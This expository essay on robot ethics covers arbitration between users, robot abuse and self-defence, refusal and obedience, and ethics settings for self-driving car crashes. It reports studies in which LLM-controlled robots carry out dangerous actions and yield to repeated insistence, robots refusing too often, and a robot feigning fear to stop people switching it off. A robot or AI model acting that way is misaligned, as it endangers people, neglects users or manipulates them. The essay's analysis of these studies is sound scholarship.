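A personal setting doesn't help when two people want the same robot at once. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a robot in a public place to decide between users. Each user gives the robot an ethical profile that ranks from 1 to 5 how much priority people in various situations deserve. The ranks apply to everybody, so Alice's profile also includes the priority she would give a stranger with a small child.

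| Give precedence to | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. The robot then negotiates with itself on behalf of both. It presents one person's claim, a condition at a time, and scores it with the other person's ranks:

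U = score of the claimant's conditions presented so far − score of all the other person's own conditions

If U is above zero, the robot treats the other person as agreeing to give way.

Bob interrupted, so the robot scores his claim first. By Alice's ranks, being elderly scores 2, while her child and urgency score 4 + 3 = 7, so U is 2 − 7 = −5 and the robot rejects his claim. It then scores Alice's claim by Bob's ranks. If it presents the child first, the child scores 5 against 4 for being elderly, so U is 1 and Bob gives way. Both of her conditions together would score 8 against 4.

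The order in which the robot presents the conditions can matter, though. If it presented Alice's urgency first, the score would be 3 against 4. Bob has no second condition to put forward, so the negotiation would end without agreement. The robot would then use a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Alice would still win under that rule because she arrived first, but Bob would win if he had arrived before her.

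Reichert and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with ten invented users. They worked out the right result by hand for all 45 pairs of users, with each person in turn as the one interrupting, and the robot matched all 90 answers. It usually decided in 1 to 1.6 seconds, even with 100 kinds of priority to consider. The simulation could not test whether real people would find the results fair. That would require user studies, which the team suggests as a next step.

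One reason to doubt the method is that it adds up ranks as if they were amounts. Under Alice's profile, someone with both urgency and crowd anxiety scores 6 and gets priority over someone with a health condition, who scores 5, even though Alice ranked health highest. Users can also benefit from selfish profiles. If Bob gave elderly people a 5 and everyone else a 1, his profile would never require him to give way to Alice, and under first come, first served he would keep the robot whenever he had it first. Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate. Their robot would check some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but they leave the problem of determined cheats to later work.

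### Whose rankings count

Any method of combining people's views depends on earlier moral choices. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, identify three: whose views count, how to find out and measure those views, and which procedure turns them into a decision. They add that no procedure can have every property people would want.

Majority voting, for example, can fail to settle what the robot should do. Suppose Emma's robot can bring the drink, try to talk her out of it before bringing it, or refuse. Emma prefers them in that order. Her daughter most wants the robot to try persuasion, then to refuse, and least wants it simply to bring the drink. The nurse wants it to refuse, but if Emma will get the drink anyway, he would rather the robot didn't pester her first. Emma and the nurse therefore prefer simply bringing the drink to trying persuasion,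 Emma and her daughter prefer persuasion to refusal, and the daughter and the nurse prefer refusal to simply bringing the drink. Whichever option the robot chooses, two of the three would prefer a different one.

A designer could get round this by scoring the options or giving one person the deciding vote, but either would favour somebody. Reichert and colleagues face a similar problem when they consider extending their method to more people. They don't know what the robot should do if several interrupting users agree that one of them should go next but the person being served disagrees.

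It is reasonable to weigh Alice's and Bob's views against each other because they have roughly equal claims to a robot in a shopping centre, but Emma, her daughter and the nurse don't have equal claims over what Emma drinks. The daughter can decide whether to buy the bottle, and the nurse can decide what he is willing to carry. Neither would have a say in whether Emma opened the cupboard if she could still walk to it, and they don't gain one because she needs a robot to get there.

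## A robot hit by its owner: resisting, refusing and obeying

If Emma's robot refuses to bring her a drink, she may lose her temper and throw a cup at it. A human carer could catch her arm, step back, protest or give in. A robot's designers have to decide beforehand which of these it may do, and in this case the attacker may also be the robot's owner.

A robot that pushes its owner's arm away is using force. It could instead move out of reach, say that it objects, or refuse the owner's next order. Restraint also involves force, but it protects the person rather than the robot, as when a robot grips a confused man's arm at the front door. A robot could refuse every harmful order without touching anybody, although people tend to call all of these responses disobedience.

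### Judging a robot that hits back

*The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) gives examples of people attacking robots. Somebody destroyed a hitchhiking robot in Philadelphia, and a drunk man assaulted a security robot in a Californian car park. Bartneck and Keijsers wanted to know whether people judge such abuse differently from abuse of a human, but researchers can't subject volunteers to real violence for comparison.

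In 2019 the special-effects company Corridor Digital made a spoof video in which engineers torment Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, until it turns on them. The robot was a computer image laid over film of an actor, so the same violence existed in two versions, one with a robot victim and one with a human victim. Bartneck and Keijsers cut each version into 16 clips. In 14 of them people insult, kick, taunt or, in one clip, shoot at the victim. In the other two the victim fights back.

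The researchers recruited 166 people online and excluded 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. Of the remaining 127, 59 watched the human version and 68 the robot version. After each clip, participants rated the behaviour on a seven-point scale: forbidden (1), unacceptable, frowned upon, discretionary, suggested, called for and required (7). They also rated how violent and abusive it was, and how far the attacker meant to do harm.

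| Average acceptability | Human victim | Robot victim |
|---|---|---|
| Others abuse the victim (14 clips) | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| The victim fights back (2 clips) | 3.74 | 2.99 |

Only the difference in the bottom row is statistically significant. Viewers condemned the abuse of the robot and of the human about equally, but they disapproved of the robot fighting back and came close to saying that the human could choose whether to do so. They also saw the robot's blows as more abusive, although the movements were identical, and this perception accounted for the whole difference in acceptability. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right of self-defence, much as many people think about animals. Viewers may also just have found a violent robot more frightening.

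The result for abuse is less certain than it looks. Given the figures, there could be a real difference of about a third of a point. When Bartneck and Keijsers included the participants they had excluded, abusing the robot was rated slightly more acceptable, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also didn't tell viewers whether the robot could feel pain.

Researchers can use films of staged violence to learn how people judge a scene, and can compare versions that differ only in the victim to learn which judgements depend on the victim. But these films are poor evidence of what the same people would do. When researchers repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the pupil who receives electric shocks, every participant went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40 per cent in Milgram's version with a human pupil. In another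 experiment, everyone told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so.

### A robot that begs

The second of those experiments used a very simple robot that couldn't protest, but Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested one that could in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*. Each of 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the small humanoid robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter secretly controlled Nao from another room. Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. About half of them then heard Nao cry "No! Please do not switch me off!" and say it was scared.

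Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. They hesitated longest, for an average of 14.4 seconds, when the pleading robot had been businesslike beforehand, compared with 6.2 seconds when it had chatted and joked. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had formed. But times in the businesslike group varied so much that a few very slow people may have raised the average. Some participants who left Nao on felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

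Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, describe a similar effect. Participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of drink cans, including a red one it had apparently just built. The robot protested about the red tower and, if they insisted, showed signs of distress. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot would have given in.

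A protest can therefore stop people without force, which would be valuable if the owner were about to hit a child. But a robot that claims to be scared when it isn't is manipulating its owner. Britain's fourth principle rules this out for vulnerable users, such as a lonely patient who can't bring herself to switch off a pleading machine. A robot that someone is hitting could instead give a true reason to stop, such as "You are damaging the arm I use to lift you."

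### The case for never fighting back

Self-defence justifies force because the person under attack has a body and a life to protect. As far as anyone knows, today's robots have no welfare, so an owner who attacks hers loses money and perhaps a service she relies on. Knocking an old woman over to save a robot's arm would be disproportionate. The British principles don't allow robot self-defence either. Some philosophers think cruelty to a robot is wrong because of what it shows about the attacker's character. They may be right, but that would give the owner a reason to stop without justifying the robot in hitting her.

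A robot's force is also dangerous. A robot strong enough to lift a patient can break her wrist, and a light push can cause a frail person to fall and die.

The robot may also be wrong about what is happening. A son giving his father chest compressions looks a lot like a man pounding someone on the floor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robots in a town witness 10,000 rough physical contacts in a year, that 50 of these are attacks, and that the robots classify 98 per cent of both kinds correctly. They would recognise 49 of the attacks but also mistake 199 harmless contacts for attacks, so about four-fifths of their interventions would be against people who had done nothing wrong.

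These arguments support a fixed constraint that a robot must never strike, push, grip or hold a person to protect itself. The owner should not be able to change this, because an owner who switched resistance on could use it against a spouse or a visitor. If robots ever have welfare, the argument from proportion will weaken, but the dangers of force and error will remain.

A robot need not be banned from moving away when someone hits it. A sensible default would be to back slowly out of arm's reach. The owner could turn this off, since she is entitled to ruin her own robot as long as the broken robot endangers nobody.

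### Where withdrawing is not enough

A patient may hit a robot while it is holding him in the air, perhaps because the sling is hurting him. If the robot let go and retreated, he would fall. It has to keep holding him despite the blows, lower him at a safe speed and only then move back. Supporting someone's weight must therefore take priority over withdrawing, and no setting should reverse that order.

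A small child who hits the family robot with a toy is in no danger from it as long as it keeps still. If it backs away, it could knock her over if she is holding on to it or standing behind it. The robot can tell her to stop and let a parent know, and at worst she will break it.

A confused man may be hitting the robot because it frightens him. Moving away would probably calm him better than objecting repeatedly, but if he is alone and the hob is on, the robot shouldn't leave him altogether. It could keep its distance, stay where it can see him, and call someone he knows. This works reasonably well, provided that someone answers.

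They work less well when the owner attacks another person, because the victim does have a body to defend. The robot can refuse to help the attacker, say loudly that it is calling the police, and call them. An owner's order to keep quiet should not prevent this. But the police may take ten minutes to arrive, when a human bystander might have pulled the attacker off within seconds. If the ban on force also covers defending others, some people will suffer injuries that a robot could have prevented.

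The ban should probably cover them for now, because robots would probably make too many mistakes. A false alarm to the police wastes time, but a robot that drags a son off his father during chest compressions could kill the father. A possible exception is a robot light and slow enough not to hurt anyone, which could put itself between the attacker and the victim. Since it can't suffer, it is better suited to acting as a shield than any human.

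### Holding people back for their own good

Restraining a competent person for her own good is crude paternalism. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a user should be able to overrule a robot that merely refuses an order because obeying would endanger her. If she may overrule a refusal, the robot can hardly be entitled to restrain her. The people Vanderelst surveyed about a patient who refuses medicine also agreed that a robot should never restrain the patient.

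The right response is less certain when someone no longer understands the danger. If a man with dementia heads for the front door in his pyjamas on a freezing night, a human carer might hold him back, but she can feel how hard he is pulling, talk to him, loosen her grip and answer for what she did. A robot that held him might bruise or terrify him. It could instead switch on the lights, wake his daughter, offer him a coat, and go with him if he leaves. Blocking the doorway would also be restraint, because it would keep him in as a locked door does. His family and doctors, not the robot, should decide whether he needs a locked door, with whatever legal safeguards apply.

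Physical guidance is acceptable, and hardly counts as restraint, when the person has agreed to it in advance and can end it. As Mirsky (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, a guide dog will refuse to step in front of a car, and may pull its handler away from an obstacle. A robot guide could reasonably do the same. The handler knows about this behaviour when she takes the dog, wants it, and can let go of the harness at any time, none of which is true of a patient in a robot's grip.

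### When a robot may reject an order

Refusing needs no force, so designers can allow much more of it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, proposed five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Priority and timing: can it do this right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
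5. Permissibility: would doing it violate any normative principle?

Few people would object to a robot refusing an order because it can't carry it out. The fourth condition tests who is giving the order, which Asimov's Second Law did not. In Briggs and Scheutz's software, a supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain others. The fifth condition matters even when the person is fully entitled to give orders. In an example from Briggs and colleagues, a builder asks his robot for one more plank, and it rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

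Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system with a Nao robot on a table. When told to sit down and stand up, the robot said "Okay" and did so. Then a man told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected the edge of the table, and it answered that it couldn't, because there was no support ahead. He repeated the order, and it objected that this was unsafe. He said, "I will catch you." The robot replied "Okay", and at the next order it walked off the edge. According to Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, he caught it in his arms.

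The robot's rule was that nobody has to do something that might harm an agent, and it counted itself as an agent. His promise to catch it created an exception. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* noted that this reverses Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot puts its own safety above an order. The robot has no welfare, but its refusal mainly protects the owner from an expensive mistake, and the owner can overrule it in one sentence. The robot accepted his promise with no way of checking that he would keep it, which would matter a great deal if the order had endangered a person. The exchange was a demonstration with hand-written explanations, not a test with ordinary users.

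Mirsky describes a later five-step model in which the robot also looks further ahead. The robot keeps a standing goal such as its user's safety, interprets the immediate order, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against both the order and the standing goal, and mediates if they conflict. A guide robot might find the next turn safe but infer that the route leads to a crossing its user can't manage. It could suggest another route immediately, and would override her only as a last resort.

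Slavkovik and colleagues ask which refusals a person should be able to overrule.

| Why the robot refuses | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger others or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| It would be illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

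To overrule a refusal, the user must have the authority and accept liability for the result. The distinction between endangering oneself and endangering others is right, and it matches what Emma may decide about her own drinking. The row about illegal and unethical orders is too permissive. One example from Slavkovik and colleagues is an assistant told to send fraudulent emails to a list of people. Like workers standing next to an industrial robot, the recipients haven't agreed to the risk, and the user's promise to accept liability doesn't change that.

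How a robot words a refusal affects what people think of it. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 Americans videos in which a player asks the humanoid robot Pepper either for a hint in a board game or to check another player's wallet for money. Pepper responds with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less for it, and they found the mild question a little too soft for the wallet request. An owner could reasonably choose how blunt her robot is about small matters, as long as it still makes a serious refusal clear.

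### When disobeying serves the owner better

An owner can also give an order that is a mistake by her own standards. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, built a mathematical model of this situation. At each step the owner orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. Both want what is best for her. The value of an action to her is

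R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a feature of the action, such as how warm it keeps the room, and each θ is how much she cares about that feature. She knows the θ values and the robot doesn't.

She usually gives good orders but sometimes slips. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to e^(R/β), so the better the action, the more likely she is to choose it. The number β measures how erratic she is. When β is close to zero she almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large her orders are nearly random. The robot estimates the θ values from her orders so far and picks the action that looks best by its estimate. Its advantage over an obedient robot is

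Δ = the average of (value of the robot's choice − value of her order)

If the owner never makes mistakes, the best possible robot always obeys her. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot does better on average than one that always obeys. It can do so only by sometimes disobeying, because the two robots do equally well whenever it follows her order. An owner who makes more mistakes can gain more from such a robot in the long run, but her orders are also worse evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn.

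Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of an owner's orders are mistaken. Out of 100 orders, an obedient robot does the wrong thing 10 times. A robot that acts on its own judgement makes 5 mistakes if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and 20 if it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If all mistakes are equally bad, the owner is better off with the obedient robot only in the second case. But if the robot's own mistakes did three times as much damage as the owner's, perhaps because nobody was expecting them, the obedient robot would be better in both cases, since even 5 of the robot's mistakes would do as much damage as 15 of the owner's.

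The robot's error rate depends largely on whether its model includes everything its owner cares about. For example, a woman might tell her robot to leave the bedroom window open in January because she likes to hear the birds. If the model includes only warmth and heating bills, the robot takes the order for a mistake and closes the window, and it does the same the next time. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features made the safer error of obeying too often, and still did better than blindly obedient ones.

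Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect the problem. Under one common method of estimation, a robot should nearly always be able to find some set of wishes that explains a single order taken by itself. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something. They had the robot obey its first ten orders while it ran this check, and keep obeying if its model failed the check. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

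This is good advice for the window, but it doesn't apply to orders that hurt somebody else, because the model includes only one person, and her wishes are its only measure of success.

### Do robots refuse when they should?

People seem to want robots to refuse dangerous orders. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, gave 54 people, mostly young Ukrainians, ten stories in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order, such as to lift a crate too heavy for it. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative.

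Because every order in the stories was risky, the ratings don't show how people react to a needless refusal. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that choose between acting, asking and refusing, cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something over one that refused. Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to decide when to refuse. Their safest robot's refusals rose from about 16 to 31 per session when they tested it on unfamiliar kinds of users and less reliable information. For someone who depends on a robot to get out of bed, that many refusals could be a form of neglect.

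Robots run by large AI models currently have the opposite problem and often fail to refuse harmful requests. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five harmful tasks, including stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests when users asked for instructions in text, but only 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real two-armed robot, models that steered the grippers refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. When a model didn't refuse, it had often misidentified an object. But one model read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21.

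*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models with orders that sound harmless and are dangerous only because of the surroundings. In one, a robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The share of dangerous actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent when the models controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models that anyone can download, and the three closed models showed no measurable change. Sun and colleagues, however, tested only closed models and found that all of them refused less once they controlled a robot. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also used different tasks and different ways of controlling the robot, and either could be the reason.

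Alt's results are also relevant to angry owners. When a model refused, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without adding any information about the danger. The models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. In 73 per cent of the dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead.

Asking a robot to judge an order before it moves may be a fairly simple remedy. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* describes a 2026 test of this check on a model that controlled a robot arm. While acting, the model refused none of 15 hazardous orders. Its notes were almost all about grasping and moving, and mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps. When asked about the same orders before the first movement, it refused all 15, and it accepted all 15 harmless ones. Fifteen trials are few, but the result supports Briggs and Scheutz's older design,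 in which the robot decides whether to accept an order before it starts work.

A robot would need to check for danger throughout a task, because a check at the start would miss dangers that appear later, such as a toddler who wanders into the kitchen while the robot is carrying a hot pan. If an order endangers someone other than the owner, the software should treat the robot's refusal as final, so that the owner can't reverse it by repeating the order.

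## The ethical knob: car settings that put strangers at risk

A robot can refuse a dangerous order, but its owner can also put strangers at risk without giving one, by choosing a setting weeks beforehand. This problem is sharpest for self-driving cars. A car may face a crash in which every manoeuvre could kill somebody, and its makers have to decide in advance how it will respond. A human driver in that position has a fraction of a second to react, and nobody expects her to follow a principle.

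Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), three legal scholars at the University of Bologna, suggested letting the passenger choose the rule. *The Ethical Knob* describes a control with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save others. In impartial mode, every life counts the same, so the car does whatever kills the fewest people. In egoistic mode, it sacrifices pedestrians and passers-by to save its passengers. The passenger could change the setting for each trip, for instance when she has a child on board.

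A personal ethics setting lets each passenger choose their car's crash rule, while a mandatory ethics setting applies one rule to all cars. Misselhorn avoided having to choose between the two by restricting her learning robot to cases that mainly affect its user, but a car's crash rule always affects other people.

### Three crashes and who answers for them

Contissa and colleagues discuss three scenarios in which the car can't stop in time and the person inside did nothing to cause the danger:

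- A: going straight kills several pedestrians, and swerving kills one passer-by.
- B: going straight kills one pedestrian, and swerving kills the car's passenger.
- C: going straight kills several pedestrians, and swerving kills the car's passenger.

The table shows how they think the law would judge going straight, depending on who made the choice.

| Scenario | Driver at the wheel | Programmer of a fixed rule | Passenger with a knob |
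|---|---|---|---|
| A | Justified | Doubtful | The knob has no effect, and the car should swerve |
| B | Necessity excuses her | Depends on the country | Necessity may excuse her |
| C | Necessity excuses her | Unjustified everywhere | Necessity may excuse her |

In scenario A, a driver who does nothing lets several people die, which the law treats more leniently than steering into someone. Neither a programmer nor a passenger who sets the knob can rely on this distinction, because each deliberately chooses the outcome in advance, whether or not the car swerves.

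The other two scenarios depend on necessity, a defence for people who cause proportionate harm to escape a serious danger that they didn't create and can't otherwise avoid. A driver can use this defence when she saves her own life, but a programmer is in no danger himself, and many lawyers doubt that he can use it to justify killing one innocent person to save another. A manufacturer could therefore be punished for programming a car to do what a driver may lawfully do. The knob is meant to solve this problem by giving the choice, and the responsibility for it, to the person whose life is at stake. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

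The argument from necessity is the weakest part of the proposal. Contissa and colleagues say the passenger can't excuse herself as having merely let people die, because she chose her setting in advance. But choosing in advance also means she was in no present danger when she chose. They reply that she anticipated the danger, but people who plan a harmful act also anticipate what will happen. The defence also requires proportion, so it is hard to see how it could cover scenario C, where several people die to save one.

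### How the knob weighs two lives

In a real crash, the car would know only roughly how likely each manoeuvre is to kill someone. Contissa and colleagues therefore also describe a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, *x*, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight of a stranger's. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death:

score for swerving = x × (probability that swerving kills the passenger)

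score for going straight = (1 − x) × (probability that going straight kills the stranger)

It then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower score.

Suppose a passenger sets the knob to 0.6, so that her own life counts one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Swerving would kill her with a probability of 0.5, and going straight would kill a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9. The car swerves because swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is lower than the 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.7, the score for going straight falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the car goes straight. With equal weights, it would still have swerved, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is less than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The passenger's setting has therefore exposed the pedestrian to a 0.7 risk of death to spare her a 0.5 risk.

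If *p* is the passenger's risk from swerving and *q* the stranger's risk from going straight, the car goes straight whenever

x > q / (p + q)

The threshold is 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64, in the first case and 0.7 / 1.2, or about 0.58, in the second. A setting of 0.6 lies between them. Few passengers could predict from the knob's position which way the car would go.

High settings have much worse results. At 0.99, the passenger's life counts 99 times as much as a stranger's. Suppose going straight is certain to kill a pedestrian, and swerving carries a 2 per cent risk of killing the passenger. The weighted harm is 0.01 for going straight and about 0.02 for swerving, so the car kills the pedestrian, even though swerving would give a 98 per cent chance that nobody died. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should excuse this, and leave it to legislators and courts to set the maximum.

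When more people are involved, the car multiplies each score by the number at risk. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the scores in the first example become 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 for swerving and 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 for going straight, so the car now goes straight.

Adding up risks like this is itself a moral choice. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 probability of death, while swerving gives three passers-by a probability of 0.6 each. Going straight causes 0.9 expected deaths and swerving 1.8, so a car that minimises deaths goes straight. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, that favours whoever would be worst off. A car following it would swerve, because the person at greatest risk would then face a 0.6 probability of death instead of 0.9. Contissa and colleagues object that someone who didn't know which of the four people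 she was would prefer the car to go straight, since her risk would then be 0.9 / 4, or 22.5 per cent, instead of 45 per cent. This objection is good when death is the only harm, but Leben's rule is more plausible when the injuries differ in severity, for example if one person would lose the use of both legs and three others the use of one leg each.

Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues later had a simulated car learn its own knob position from past collisions, as a compromise between passengers' preferences and social values (*A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, 2020). Passengers would not have to pick a number, but somebody would still have to decide how much the social values count.

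### Why selfish settings could leave everyone worse off

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller think the state should impose one rule on all cars: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They argue that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

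Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises an example in which three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other. Each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. One of the cars, chosen at random, must decide which car's occupants die. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone always dies, so there is one death. If both protect their own passengers, one or two people die with equal probability, an average of 1.5 deaths.

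The example also gives each person's own risk of death.

| | The others minimise deaths | The others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| You minimise deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| You protect yourself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Setting your car to protect you halves your risk if everyone else's car minimises deaths, and still lowers it if they don't. Everyone has a reason to choose the selfish setting, but if they all do, each faces a risk of 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they would face if every car minimised deaths. People would do better to accept a rule that binds everyone.

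The argument depends on people sharing the risks equally. A sales representative who drives alone all day would always die under the mandatory rule, while his risk under selfish settings would be only 1/2. The rule may still be fair to him, but it is not in his interest. Pedestrians, by contrast, gain nothing from selfish settings because they have no car to protect them.

The example also assumes that people care only about their own survival. In a representative German survey by Krügel, participants who chose manoeuvres for a self-driving car were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. If enough passengers felt this way, the dilemma would be milder. The survey also described risks rather than certain deaths, which is closer to ordinary traffic.

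Even if the argument succeeds, it supports having a common rule more than it supports this one. A law that only banned settings above 0.5 would also stop people from protecting themselves at others' expense, while leaving them free to be more generous.

### Who should choose?

Jason Millar, a philosopher of technology, makes the best-known case for user choice. He regards a car's crash rule as a moral proxy, a device that carries out a moral decision on somebody's behalf, and thinks the user should make that decision rather than the designer. He compares this to medicine, where a doctor may know more than the patient but still needs the patient's consent. In his view, a designer who settles such a personal question in secret is being paternalistic.

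The comparison between a passenger and a patient works when the passenger risks only her own life. If a car must either hit a wall or drive off an empty bridge, she may reasonably choose between them. But a patient's consent covers what happens to her own body, and a passenger can't consent for a pedestrian. In a poll Millar reported, 64 per cent of respondents said they would let the car kill a child to save themselves. Their honest answers are useful, but they don't justify giving passengers that choice.

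A knob appeals to manufacturers for a different reason, which is that it seems to free them from blame. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, imagines a car that can swerve and kill one person or continue and kill five. The manufacturer can be blamed for killing the one if the car swerves, and for ignoring the five if it doesn't. Lin opposes letting customers decide, although in a survey he cites, 44 per cent of respondents wanted a personal setting and only 12 per cent wanted the manufacturer to decide. Contissa and colleagues accept one of his points, that a manufacturer which offers an illegal option is liable along with the passenger who selects it. They therefore can't promise manufacturers that a knob will remove the blame unless somebody first decides which settings are legal.

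Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, still defend user choice. Without an ethics setting, they argue, a car follows whatever its learning algorithms produce, which may look random to the people it affects. With a setting, a person makes the decision and can be held responsible for it, which narrows the responsibility gap. They would have regulators forbid settings that discriminate by race or gender, just as the law requires people to wear seat belts. Many of their examples, such as choosing a route with lower emissions or slowing down to let another car join a busy road, are much less dramatic than a fatal crash.

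These milder settings are easy to accept. But an egoistic setting doesn't become permissible because we can name the person responsible for it, and pedestrians presumably care more about surviving than about knowing who is to blame. If Soltanzadeh and colleagues would ban racist settings because such settings facilitate serious harm to others, they need to explain why a setting that kills two strangers to save one passenger is different.

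Paul Formosa, another philosopher, proposes a compromise in which the state mandates the default settings and users can change them within limits. He draws on research into how the way options are presented affects what people choose. Since many people never change a default, this would probably make most cars impartial while letting a determined minority act on their own views. The protection for pedestrians depends almost entirely on the limits, because a default of 0.5 wouldn't help a pedestrian who meets one of the few cars set to 0.99.

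The best limit would let an adult travelling alone set the car to value her life less than a stranger's, but not more. Even altruistic settings become a problem when she has passengers, because a mother who chooses one also gives her children's lives less weight. The car should ignore altruistic settings unless everyone on board is an adult who has agreed to them.

### Cars with no crash rule

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish and would use strangers merely as means, since nobody has agreed to be run over so that a passenger can live. A mandatory setting would take the most serious decisions away from individuals, and the state would then be the one using people as means.

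Bracanović thinks utilitarians should also worry about a mandatory setting that sacrifices whoever happens to be outnumbered. Most utilitarians oppose doctors secretly killing a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs, because people would become afraid of hospitals. The setting could make people afraid of streets in the same way. He proposes a car with no rule for choosing one human life over another. He admits that the mandatory setting would save more lives, but does not think this justifies the moral damage.

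The hospital analogy is weak. The visitor is in no danger until the doctors attack him, and the doctors didn't make the five patients ill. A car that can't stop is already about to kill someone. In a 1967 paper, the philosopher Philippa Foot discussed the driver of a runaway tram who must hit either five people or one. She thought he could steer towards the one, because he would be killing someone on either track. Bracanović also offers no evidence that pedestrians would fear a safer car more than they fear human drivers, who might also swerve into them.

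It is also hard to build a car that doesn't choose between people. If a manufacturer programs it to always brake in a straight line, that rule determines who dies just as a knob does, even though it involves no comparison of lives. Krügel argues that such rules can't avoid the issue, because a self-driving car distributes risk even in normal traffic. When it passes a cyclist while a lorry is in the next lane, moving half a metre towards the lorry makes the cyclist safer and the passenger less safe. A car overtakes cyclists every day, so a knob could matter far more here than in the rare crash where somebody must die.

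Bracanović's proposal does have one advantage. The car needs no information about whom it might hit, so it can't discriminate between people. He imagines a later version of the mandatory setting that considers people's health, profession and criminal record. But a law can forbid the use of personal characteristics and still let the car count the people it might hit.

### What people want and what they would buy

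*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many studies that have asked the public about these crashes. In one, from 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed 1,928 Americans online. Three quarters thought driverless cars should minimise the number of victims. But few wanted to buy such a car, and respondents were even more reluctant when they imagined their family in it. Most also seemed to oppose a law imposing the rule.

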